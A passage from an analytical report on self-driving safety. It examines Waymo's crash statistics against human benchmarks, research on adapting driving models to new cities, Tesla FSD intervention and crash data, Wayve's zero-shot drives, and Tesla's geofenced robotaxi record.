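If Waymo avoids the most dangerous 5% of human miles, those miles would have to contain about 83% of all human injury crashes to produce an 82% reduction on their own. They would be more than 90 times as dangerous per mile as the rest, whereas the worst weekend nights in Scanlon and colleagues' data are about six times as dangerous as the average. Avoiding such miles could account for a few percentage points of the reduction, but hardly for most of it.

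Leaving out freeways does not explain the record either. Across 50 urban areas, Waymo found that human drivers' fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Starting with freeways would have avoided the most dangerous miles, but Waymo started with surface streets because freeways were harder for it to master and validate, as its later trouble with construction zones confirmed.

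The crash data do not yet show how Waymo compares with human drivers on freeways. Waymo says it focuses on surface streets because its freeway mileage is still too small for a statistical comparison. However, it appears to calculate its crash rates using all 271.3 million miles, which may include some freeway miles. The effect would be small. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways, and the human injury rate there were lower by the same factor of 2.3, the reduction in injury crashes would be 81% instead of 82%.

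Within their operating domain, Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver, in several cities and at all hours. Their record can't be explained by a lack of difficult situations, because busy streets produce a huge variety of situations and people constantly misbehave on them.

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving, because otherwise its crash rates would not be so low. This is convincing for situations common enough to cause a noticeable share of crashes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much weaker for rare ones. If a car met a certain situation once every 10 million miles and injured someone each time, that would add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, and the overall reduction relative to human drivers would still be about 80%. Dozens of situations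 a hundred times rarer could go unnoticed in the same way.

Crash data also leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash. Hawkins (2026) reported in March that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The November freeway incidents led to the largest withdrawal in Waymo's history, but they apparently involved no collisions and so would not have raised the crash rate. The crash rate also doesn't count cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

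### Why fatal crashes are still hard to judge

Kalra and Paddock based their estimate of 275 million miles on the national death rate, so it is a poor guide for any one city. In Waymo's study of 50 urban areas, drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, so the distance needed depends heavily on where a fleet operates.

There have also been too few deaths to conclude much about death rates. Robotaxi and other autonomous vehicle companies together had reported two deaths to NHTSA since 2021, according to the California State Assembly paper of June 2026. If both had been in crashes involving Waymo, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's death rate would be about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09, is well inside that range.

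Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths, and says it will publish a comparison when it has enough miles to detect a difference. Meanwhile, its researchers have reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is partly to be expected, since the software doesn't speed or drive drunk. The second is more impressive, but it depends on how realistic the simulation was.

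For now, serious injuries are better evidence than deaths. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers but just as many deaths would have to fail in some unusual way that was nearly always fatal. That is possible, particularly at freeway speeds, but the street data show no sign of it.

### Whether the rate stayed low as the service grew

Waymo's first public safety data, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), covered only 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix, with one collision. By October 2023 the company had driven 7.1 million driverless miles in three cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues calculated 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for that period, compared with a human benchmark of 2.80, and originally reported an 85% reduction. Later accounts of the study give 80%. The 0.41 rate is based on only three crashes, so the fleet's true rate could have been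 three times as high.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles, eight times as many as the previous major study. That was enough to divide crashes into 11 types and still find significant differences. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly less common. The same pattern appears in the data through June 2026, which cover nearly five times as many miles.

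The overall percentages have barely changed since then. In its update covering 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The current figures are 95%, 82% and 82%. But these figures include every mile since the service began, so the older miles could hide a recent decline in safety.

Subtracting one update from the next gives the crash rate for the most recent miles alone. Waymo had estimated 707 fewer injury crashes through March 2026, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 155 actual crashes. The total was 183 by the end of June, so the fleet had about 28 injury crashes in the latest 51 million miles, or 0.55 per million. Rounding could put the count anywhere from 23 to 33, but even 33 would be below the long-run rate. Waymo had recently unified its Bay Area service area and added airports, which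 are awkward places to drive, and its injury crash rate did not rise.

Atlanta is the newest city in the data. In its first 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. It had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than them would have a 30% chance of having none.

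The Atlanta figures also allow a rough check of whether the cars did worse when they were new to a city. They imply about five injury crashes in those first 5.4 million miles and two in the next 3.2 million, which are too few to tell the two rates apart. There is no sign of an early burst of failures, which we might expect if the system had to learn each city from its mistakes, although supervised testing before the launch may have caught some early failures.

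Waymo's comparison leaves out ten of the metropolitan areas where it now carries passengers. Most of them opened in 2026 with small fleets, so their crash rates would still be imprecise. They include the places, such as Denver, that differ most from the older cities, and a decline in performance would be most informative there. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles supplied 89% of the miles, and their strong results can't show whether performance is worse in the omitted areas.

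## Experiments that move a driving model to a new city

A launch in a new city tests Waymo's software, maps and local preparation together, but researchers can separate such factors in simulation. They train a model on driving from one city and test it in another without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. They then add a map or some local recordings to see what restores its performance.

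### Predicting a path and driving it

In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded scene and predicts the car's path for the next few seconds. The tester measures the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took, and may also check whether the car would have hit any of the recorded vehicles if it had followed the predicted path. The model's predictions don't affect what happens next in the recording.

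In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so each choice affects the situation it faces next. If it steers 20 centimeters too far to the right, it has to continue from there. The human drivers in its training data may rarely have been in that position, so its next choice may be worse, and the error can grow until the car leaves the road. An open-loop test can't reveal this because every prediction starts from the human driver's recorded position.

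Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give opposite results. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) used nuPlan, a public set of driving data from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The study fine-tuned (further trained) an existing path planner on three of the cities and tested it in the fourth. With Singapore as the test city, the open-loop error fell by 35%, from 8.64 to 5.60 meters. But the closed-loop score also fell, from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying on the drivable part of the road fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Closed-loop scores were lower in all four cities, significantly so in three.

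The open-loop error in these experiments is an unusually weak measure because it records how far the path strays sideways from the line of the starting lane, so a car that barely moves does well. One adaptation method got a low error by planning to move only 12 meters in eight seconds.

Open-loop tests are more trustworthy for comparing larger and smaller versions of one model. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together when only the amount of training computation changed.

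### Practicing on a map of Singapore

The most informative closed-loop experiment is by Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. Their method, NOMAD, prepares a model for a city without showing it how anyone drives there. For the move from Boston to Singapore, it works as follows:

1. A neural network learns to imitate human drivers in 3,200 scenes from Boston. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so this is eight hours of recorded traffic.
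2. A program places cars at random on the lanes of a Singapore map and gives each one a goal farther along the road. It creates eight scenes for each of 3,200 map segments, 25,600 in total.
3. Copies of the Boston network drive all the cars in these scenes. The network learns by trial and error from what happens to them, over a billion simulated steps.

The reward for each car at each step is

*r* = *G* − 0.75*C* − 0.75*F*

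where *G* is 1 if the car has reached its goal, *C* is 1 if it has collided, *F* is 1 if it is off the road, and each is otherwise 0. Nothing in this reward favors smooth or considerate driving. Training therefore also subtracts a penalty that grows as the network's choices move away from those of the original Boston network. The penalty keeps the driving humanlike while letting the network change what Singapore's roads require it to change.

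The method does use some local information. The team estimated traffic density from recorded Singapore traffic and used the highest recorded starting speed on each map segment in place of a speed limit. A company could get similar information from traffic counts and road signs. Moderate errors in the density estimate made little difference.

The test used 800 recorded scenes from Singapore. A car succeeded if it came within two meters of its goal in nine seconds. The realism score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the cars' speeds, gaps and positions on the road match those of local human drivers.

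| Driver, tested in Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19% | 0.61 |
| Boston network, not adapted | 42% | 0.68 |
| Network trained to imitate 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| Boston network after NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human actions, rounded to fit the simulator | 88% | 0.81 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover different saved versions of the network, some of which succeed more often but drive a little less realistically. The human actions score below 100% only because of rounding, so NOMAD's success rate doesn't show that it drove better than people. A drive can also count as a success despite a collision, because the simulator lets the car continue afterward.

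The original network succeeded in only 56% of scenes in Boston, its home city, and its success rate was about 14 percentage points lower in Singapore. The gain from NOMAD was much larger than that drop, so part of it must have come from fixing weaknesses that had little to do with changing cities.

The method also worked elsewhere. A network trained in Singapore succeeded in 37% of Boston scenes before adaptation and 72–89% after, and realism rose from 0.66 to 0.73–0.74. In Pittsburgh, the adapted Singapore network succeeded in 79–86% of scenes, with realism of 0.72–0.73.

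Three further comparisons help explain the improvement. When the Boston network got the same kind of extra practice in Boston, it improved far less in Singapore, so practicing on the local map mattered. A network that practiced on the Singapore map without first learning from human drivers reached about 99% success, but its realism stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, so humanlike driving carried over from Boston. Adding 3,200 scenes of human driving in Singapore to the training improved on NOMAD only modestly.

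These results fit a view of robotaxi expansion between the two extremes. The network didn't have to be retrained from scratch for Singapore, but it needed training on the local roads before it drove well there.

### Road layout, traffic side and local habits

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. The table gives the percentage of cars that failed in each way.

| Failure | Boston to Singapore, before | After NOMAD | Singapore to Boston, before | After NOMAD |
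|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Collided | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| Total | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |

In Singapore, most of the unadapted network's failures involved leaving the road. In one case, two cars drifted off a road with narrower lanes than the network was used to. Practice on the map almost eliminated these failures, which suggests that road layout was a major cause. Some of them would probably have happened in Boston too, given how often the network failed there.

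Which side of the road traffic used had surprisingly little effect on success. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so the team flipped the Singapore maps to make traffic keep right. The Boston network's success rate there rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%, recovering about an eighth of what it had lost by moving. Flipping the Boston maps raised the Singapore network's success rate from 36.7% to 38.2%. NOMAD also brought comparable gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right in both cities. But driving on the wrong side can cause the worst kind of crash, and in some scenes unadapted cars drifted toward the oncoming lane and collided head-on.

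The effect of local driving habits is harder to isolate. Adding human recordings from Singapore helped modestly, which suggests that habits explain only a small part of the loss in these scenes. However, the realism score doesn't directly measure horn use, hand signals or courtesy, and a nine-second scene may end before two drivers have settled who goes first.

The experiment also excludes differences in appearance, because the simulator gives the network the positions of lanes and other vehicles. *CityGen* (2026), which introduces a test of driving models across cities, lists appearance, along with road topology and traffic patterns, as a cause of severe losses. Measuring the effect of appearance requires models that work from sensor data.

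### RoCA: from camera images to a path

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Qualcomm, tests driving models on camera images from Boston and Singapore in the public nuScenes dataset. The tests are open-loop and cover the next three seconds of driving.

RoCA adds a collection of human driving paths to an existing model and links each path to a learned description of the situations it suits. For a new scene, it finds the most similar descriptions and combines their paths using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain the result is. RoCA trains the driving model to match both these predictions and the recordings, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. In a new city, it can use its own predictions as training targets, so it can adapt the model using only images.

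The table gives the average path error and collision rate for two existing driving models, VAD and SparseDrive.

| Treatment | VAD, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | VAD, Singapore to Boston | SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 1.157 m, 0.224% | 1.014 m, 0.241% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on local recordings | 1.193 m, 0.263% | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 1.105 m, 0.190% | 0.671 m, 0.122% |
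| RoCA, no local data | 1.178 m, 0.211% | 0.791 m, 0.154% | 1.006 m, 0.198% | 0.886 m, 0.156% |
| RoCA, local images only | 1.025 m, 0.192% | 0.711 m, 0.132% | 0.951 m, 0.172% | 0.688 m, 0.115% |
| RoCA, local recordings | 0.946 m, 0.178% | 0.492 m, 0.096% | 0.890 m, 0.169% | 0.511 m, 0.104% |

RoCA halved VAD's collision rate in Singapore without using any data from that city. Part of the drop in performance was therefore due to how the model had learned from the Boston data, and better training could reduce it. For SparseDrive, local recordings mattered more. Ordinary fine-tuning on them cut its path error in Singapore by 40%, and RoCA improved on that by only five centimeters.

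The collision rates are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. The validation set has about 6,000 samples across both cities. Even if all of them were from Singapore, halving VAD's rate would mean about 13 colliding paths instead of 26. The other vehicles are also recordings, so they can't brake or swerve to avoid the car.

A small amount of local data was enough for most of the improvement. When Yasarla and colleagues adapted SparseDrive using only the 5% of Boston data for which RoCA's uncertainty was highest, its path error fell from 1.014 to 0.617 meters. This reduction was nearly 80% of the one RoCA achieved with all the Boston data.

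Adapting a model to a new place can also make it worse in the old ones. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues fine-tuned their planner on 20 scenes from a new district in Japan. Its open-loop errors in the original four areas rose by a combined 17 to 38 meters unless they mixed in scenes from those areas or protected the parts of the model that mattered most for them. Mixing in old scenes reduced the increase to about one meter. So a company that adapts its software for Denver would be wise to retest it in Phoenix.

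### Remembering streets instead of learning to drive

A model can also do well in a familiar city because it remembers particular streets. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from nuPlan, were within four meters of a training scene.

Researchers divided the cities into separate training and test areas and retrained each model. They then compared the old and new versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. Only the old versions could have trained on other drives through the same places. For three models that used cameras or lidar, the new versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale. For a model with no sensors, which couldn't recognize a place, the drop was only 1.5 points.

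Almost all the loss came from places that the old version's training drives had covered. For the most affected model, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within five meters in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The old versions also drew roads hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible ones, even though each had only the current moment's sensor data.

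About 85% of the usual nuScenes test scenes overlap with training locations. When Poh and colleagues tested SparseDrive on a version without this overlap, its average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 meters and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. If RoCA's local training and test scenes overlap in the same way, some of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from memorizing streets in the new city.

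When Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the original training data, two models lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens, Funke and Condurache had earlier found no loss from removing Pittsburgh, but they tested a different model and partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. It is still unclear whether memory matters as much in such scenes.

Robotaxis use this kind of knowledge by design, through their prior maps. Good driving on streets the fleet has covered thousands of times is therefore weaker evidence of how the cars would drive on unfamiliar streets.

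### More hours or more places

If driving ability improves predictably with data, larger datasets might eventually make local preparation unnecessary. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. The prediction error followed

*L* = *aCᵇ* + *L*∞

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is a floor that more computation doesn't lower. In 30-second closed-loop tests, larger models also had fewer failures, which the team defined as causing a collision or making much more or less progress than the human driver. But these tests did not hold out a city, and the team left the effect of the geographic mix of the data to future studies.

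*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing models in new places. The researchers, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained camera-based models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and tested them in separate areas. They estimated that cutting the smaller model's open-loop error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and cutting it by 5% about 273,000. By their fitted curve, the model's error was within about 7% of the lowest it could reach with unlimited data of the same kind.

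However, that floor is a limit of the model. A model with a larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. In closed-loop highway tests, neither model improved beyond 256 hours of data, and both left the road about once per kilometer. Such models are so far below robotaxi standards that their plateau is poor evidence of a limit on commercial systems.

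Training data from more places may help a driving model more than additional hours of data from the same places. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) studies navigation systems, not robotaxis. Success in unseen places rose with the number of training locations, while more data from the same locations had a negligible effect. In Jang's work on crash forecasts, too, the number of cities mattered more than the number of miles.

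*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) appears to give similar evidence for road driving. A model trained on a mix of two datasets had 16.5% lower prediction error on the second dataset than a model trained on the first alone, with 63,000 training scenarios in each case. But the mix included training data from the second dataset, so the result shows the value of relevant data at least as much as the value of diversity.

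### From research models to robotaxis

These experiments are good for identifying causes because researchers can change one thing while keeping the model and test scenes the same. Waymo's launch dates don't show whether a new map or local driving data matters more, but NOMAD does for one small network.

The size of the loss is much less likely to carry over to robotaxis. NOMAD's network learned from eight hours of traffic in one city, whereas Waymo's scaling study alone used about 56,000 times as much driving from several cities. A model trained on many kinds of streets should adapt better to a new city, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge Wayve's reports of zero-shot transfer to cities similar to those in its training data. Robotaxis also have safety checks and remote assistance that research models lack. On the other hand, NOMAD's network did not have to handle perception, and its simulated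 cars had simplified physics.

The Singapore test contains almost no rare events. Its 800 scenes typically contain three vehicles each, which makes about 2,400 nine-second drives, or six hours of driving. Even if every drive had succeeded, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that failures happen less than once every two hours. By comparison, Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles.

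NOMAD's remaining failures show how an incomplete map can limit practice. The Singapore maps don't mark curbside parking, so the practice scenes rarely included realistic rows of parked cars. When the network encountered many such rows in a test, it drove too cautiously to reach its goal in time. Practice on a map can prepare a car for a city's permanent roads, but not for a flood, a police officer directing traffic or a recent lane closure unless someone thinks to add them to the simulation.

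## Driving systems offered without a geofence

Some commercial systems can drive on almost any road as long as a human supervises. Tesla sells one called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and Wayve licenses another to carmakers. Neither has a geofence, so both are useful to compare with robotaxis.

### What "works anywhere" means with a driver watching

FSD uses cameras and neural networks trained on video recorded by customers' cars. It follows a route, steers, changes lanes and parks. Tesla warns on its website that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Because a driver must supervise it, FSD is a level 2 system, however long it can drive without a correction.

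A system like FSD can have a very wide domain because the driver corrects its mistakes. When FSD misreads a closed road, the driver turns the wheel and the trip continues. "Works anywhere" therefore means that the system will attempt any road and usually succeed.

The driver also decides when to switch the system on. In an investigation of Tesla's safety claims, Reuters (2026) cited research showing that motorists often avoid driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic. So each owner sets an informal operating domain that no regulator or researcher can see.

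### How often drivers take over

The best public evidence comes from Tesla owners who voluntarily log their drives in the FSD Community Tracker. The tracker counts a takeover as critical if the driver took over for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Taking over because the car chose the wrong lane is non-critical. California's official disengagement reports can't replace this data because they leave out systems below level 3 and, according to the California DMV, are not designed for comparing companies.

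Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the tracker's data, including records from 387 testers. The figures cover city and highway driving together.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 |

These numbers change as data come in. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported about 340 miles for version 13.2.9. Version 14.1 briefly reached 9,300 city miles, but only a small group of early users had it, and one more critical event could have halved the figure.

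The testers tend to be experienced enthusiasts, and neither they nor the roads they drive are a random sample. They also judge for themselves which disengagements were critical. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation, and a trusting one may not intervene when there is danger. About 76% of tester records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, so all the events come from a minority of testers. Only 17 testers had usable data on both versions 13 and 14, and results improved for 12 of them.

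The improvement since version 13 is probably real, because it is several-fold and the paired testers show no sign of a decline, but the 1,950-mile figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Tesla has much better data. According to Reuters, two large screens in its Utah office displayed miles between interventions. A former employee there said the number went "up and down like the stock market".

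### Tesla's own crash figures

Tesla prefers to publish collision figures. Its main test for a major collision is whether an airbag deployed. The FSD figure below is the one Roth used, and the others come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD, with a driver supervising | 5.3 million |
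| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 |

Tesla's comparison, in which FSD looks eight times as safe as the national average, uses a different kind of crash for each figure. Tesla counts its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but the federal data it uses count crashes in which a truck towed a vehicle away, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. For Reuters, Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan recalculated an earlier claim that Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot system went ten times as far between crashes. Using airbag crashes on both sides, he got about three times. Tesla says the towing data are the closest federal match to its own measure, but concedes that its assumptions could skew the national average in either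 direction.

Vehicle age also distorts the comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so many of the cars in the national figure lack automatic emergency braking. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Philip Koopman writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that some crashes destroy the equipment that would have reported them. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

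Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas avoids most of these problems. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its requests for exemptions in Europe, reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This is the company's best evidence, but drivers' choices about when to use the system still affect the comparison.

That effect could be large. Suppose 80% of miles on some type of road are easy and 20% are hard, and that hard miles have five times the crash rate of easy ones, whether or not FSD is on. If owners use FSD for half of all miles, all of them easy, then out of every 100 miles, the 50 manual ones include 30 easy and 20 hard. If the crash rate on easy miles is 1, the rate is 1 with FSD and (30 × 1 + 20 × 5) / 50, or 2.6, without it. FSD would appear to prevent 62% of crashes even though it had no effect on safety. Real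 drivers are surely less selective, so FSD may well help, but Tesla would have to compare miles of similar difficulty to show how much.

Even a fair comparison would measure a human and a system together, and federal reports of individual crashes can't separate the two either. Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems for July 2026, four of them fatal, a monthly record according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). More driving explains part of the increase. By May, owners were driving about 28.8 million miles a day with FSD, twice as many as in January, according to the vendor blog post *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles*. Redactions in the federal records also limit what the public can learn from them (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

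### Poor visibility and other federal investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which Teslas were using FSD in poor visibility. By July 2026, the case covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Electrek, says that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view in these crashes. The case was by then an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency closes an investigation or pursues a recall.

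NHTSA also demanded records related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021, reportedly despite warnings from its engineers that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Chief executive Elon Musk later acknowledged in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no sufficiently good radar was available.

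Nine crashes are very few for a system that has driven billions of miles. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many of those miles were driven in fog or glare, so the crash rate in those conditions is unknown. But the crashes show a weakness in relying on the driver, who has to notice that the cameras can't see and take over in time, because neither the system nor the driver prevented any of them. More training data may teach the network to slow down when its view is poor, but it can't recover detail that the cameras never captured.

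Other failures happen in ordinary conditions, such as at red lights. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

### Wayve's drives in new cities

In early 2025, Wayve drove one model through 90 cities in 90 days across Europe, North America and Asia. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes hairpin bends in the Alps, storms in Montana and narrow backstreets in Yokohama. The cars used no detailed prior maps and no region-specific settings. Under human supervision, they drove for over 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas.

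Wayve had never tested its system in 62% of the 90 cities, though it had sparse recordings from carmakers or other companies for 47% of the 90. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, were completely absent from its data. By February 2026, the company had driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities, according to its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which uses the term to mean driving without city-specific fine-tuning. That is a looser test than driving in a city absent from the model's data.

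New countries needed more preparation than new cities. When Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States, its system had to learn to keep right, turn right on red and read different signs. Wayve reported in a company release carried by Automotive World, *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, that 500 hours of American data collected over eight weeks brought the system close to its British performance. In Germany, the next country, the system's initial performance was three times as good as in its first American tests. UKTN (2025) reported that in Japan the system completed drives on the first day, and that local data doubled its score on an internal measure within a month.

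Five hundred hours is very little driving, about what 50 cars could record in two days. Wayve's results are good evidence that much of its system's driving skill transfers and that a small amount of local data fixes much of the rest, which agrees with the laboratory experiments. But "three times as well" and "doubled" mean little without the starting point, and Wayve's account of the 90 cities leaves out how often the human took over, which could have been ten times an hour or once a month.

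### Tesla's robotaxi got a geofence

Tesla narrowed its operating domain to run a service without a driver. It started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars in a limited part of Austin. A human monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car, and other staff watched remotely.

Musk had promised a "generalized AI solution" that needed no precise local maps. Reuters found that Tesla spent months filming traffic lights, signs and other features in the Austin zone. It also found that Tesla's Utah labeling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on making the Austin launch go smoothly. One former employee said Tesla had trained the car for a restricted zone and that "You can't get creative outside of that." These details come from former employees, and Tesla did not answer detailed questions, but the geofence is public.

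| Date | Tesla's robotaxi service |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Opens in Austin with monitors in the cars |
| January 2026 | First rides with no monitor aboard |
| March 2026 | One unsupervised car at a time, in a small part of Austin |
| April 2026 | Dallas and Houston added |
| August 2026 | The Austin fleet appears to run without monitors |
| September 2026 | One million unsupervised miles; the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, enters service |
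| October 2026 | 558,000 driverless miles in the best week so far |
| December 2026 | More than 1,300 vehicles by a crowdsourced count |

The March entry comes from Electrek and the August entry from *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported the total for early September. By the fall, Tesla was catching up in Austin, where it drove 438,000 driverless miles in one October week, compared with Waymo's spring average of 406,000. Nationally, Waymo still drove about seven times as much, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

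As of December 2, most of the fleet was in Texas and Florida, which have few restrictions. The Cybercab ran only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on December 10. Tesla had earlier announced service in six cities in two states, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Some of these services have few cars. In October, Houston had 34 for its whole zone, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's state permit requires a human driver.

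Tesla reports 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes supervised driving. The driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. To reach 10 million by December 2, it would have had to average about 900,000 miles a week, far more than in its best week up to late October. Either the fleet's mileage grew very fast or the total includes some supervised miles.

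### The robotaxi's crash record

Tesla's early results looked poor. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or about one every 57,000 miles. Most of these crashes presumably happened with a monitor aboard. Fortune put the crash rate at four to eight times that of human drivers, depending on the benchmark. But robotaxi operators have to report minor bumps that human drivers often don't report, so the true gap was probably smaller.

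In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter Motorhead (2026) counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026. The car had no monitor in 24 of them, a rate of about 12 per million driverless miles. Jang estimated a similar rate of 10.2 for Waymo in Austin, although the two estimates cover different periods and places. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24. With so few miles, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of injury crashes runs from almost zero to 2.8 per million miles, so Tesla's cars could be safer than Waymo's or four times as dangerous.

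The latest month's driverless figures suggest that crashes are not growing faster than miles, contrary to Motorhead's argument. There were 18 driverless crashes from May through August, by which time the fleet had driven about a million miles in total, and six in September, when it drove nearly a million more.

Five Tesla robotaxi crashes happened while a remote employee was driving the car, three of them after the first driverless rides. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox include no similar crash. Tesla's software did not directly cause these collisions, but they show situations in which it needed a person to drive.

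Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months. But the four in driverless service happened at no more than about 5 miles an hour, and both injury crashes happened during tests with a driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. NHTSA is also evaluating a petition, supported by three videos, that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes in that case.

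### Breadth and reliability in numbers

On 1,000 ten-mile trips spread across the United States, a supervised system that needs one critical intervention every 1,950 miles would complete about 995 trips without one. If a robotaxi's domain includes only 50 of those trips, the robotaxi can't attempt the other 950, so the supervised system has far greater breadth.

Without a driver to intervene, a household that made those 1,000 trips in a year, as one could, would face about five dangerous moments. A fleet driving as much as Waymo's, 3.9 million miles a week, would face 2,000 a week.

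Not every critical disengagement would have ended in a crash. They occur once every 1,950 miles, or 513 times per million miles. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. For the supervised system to match that benchmark without its driver, no more than one in 136 critical disengagements could end in an injury crash. To match Waymo, no more than about one in 770 could. The comparison is rough, partly because the tracker includes highways and the benchmark does not.

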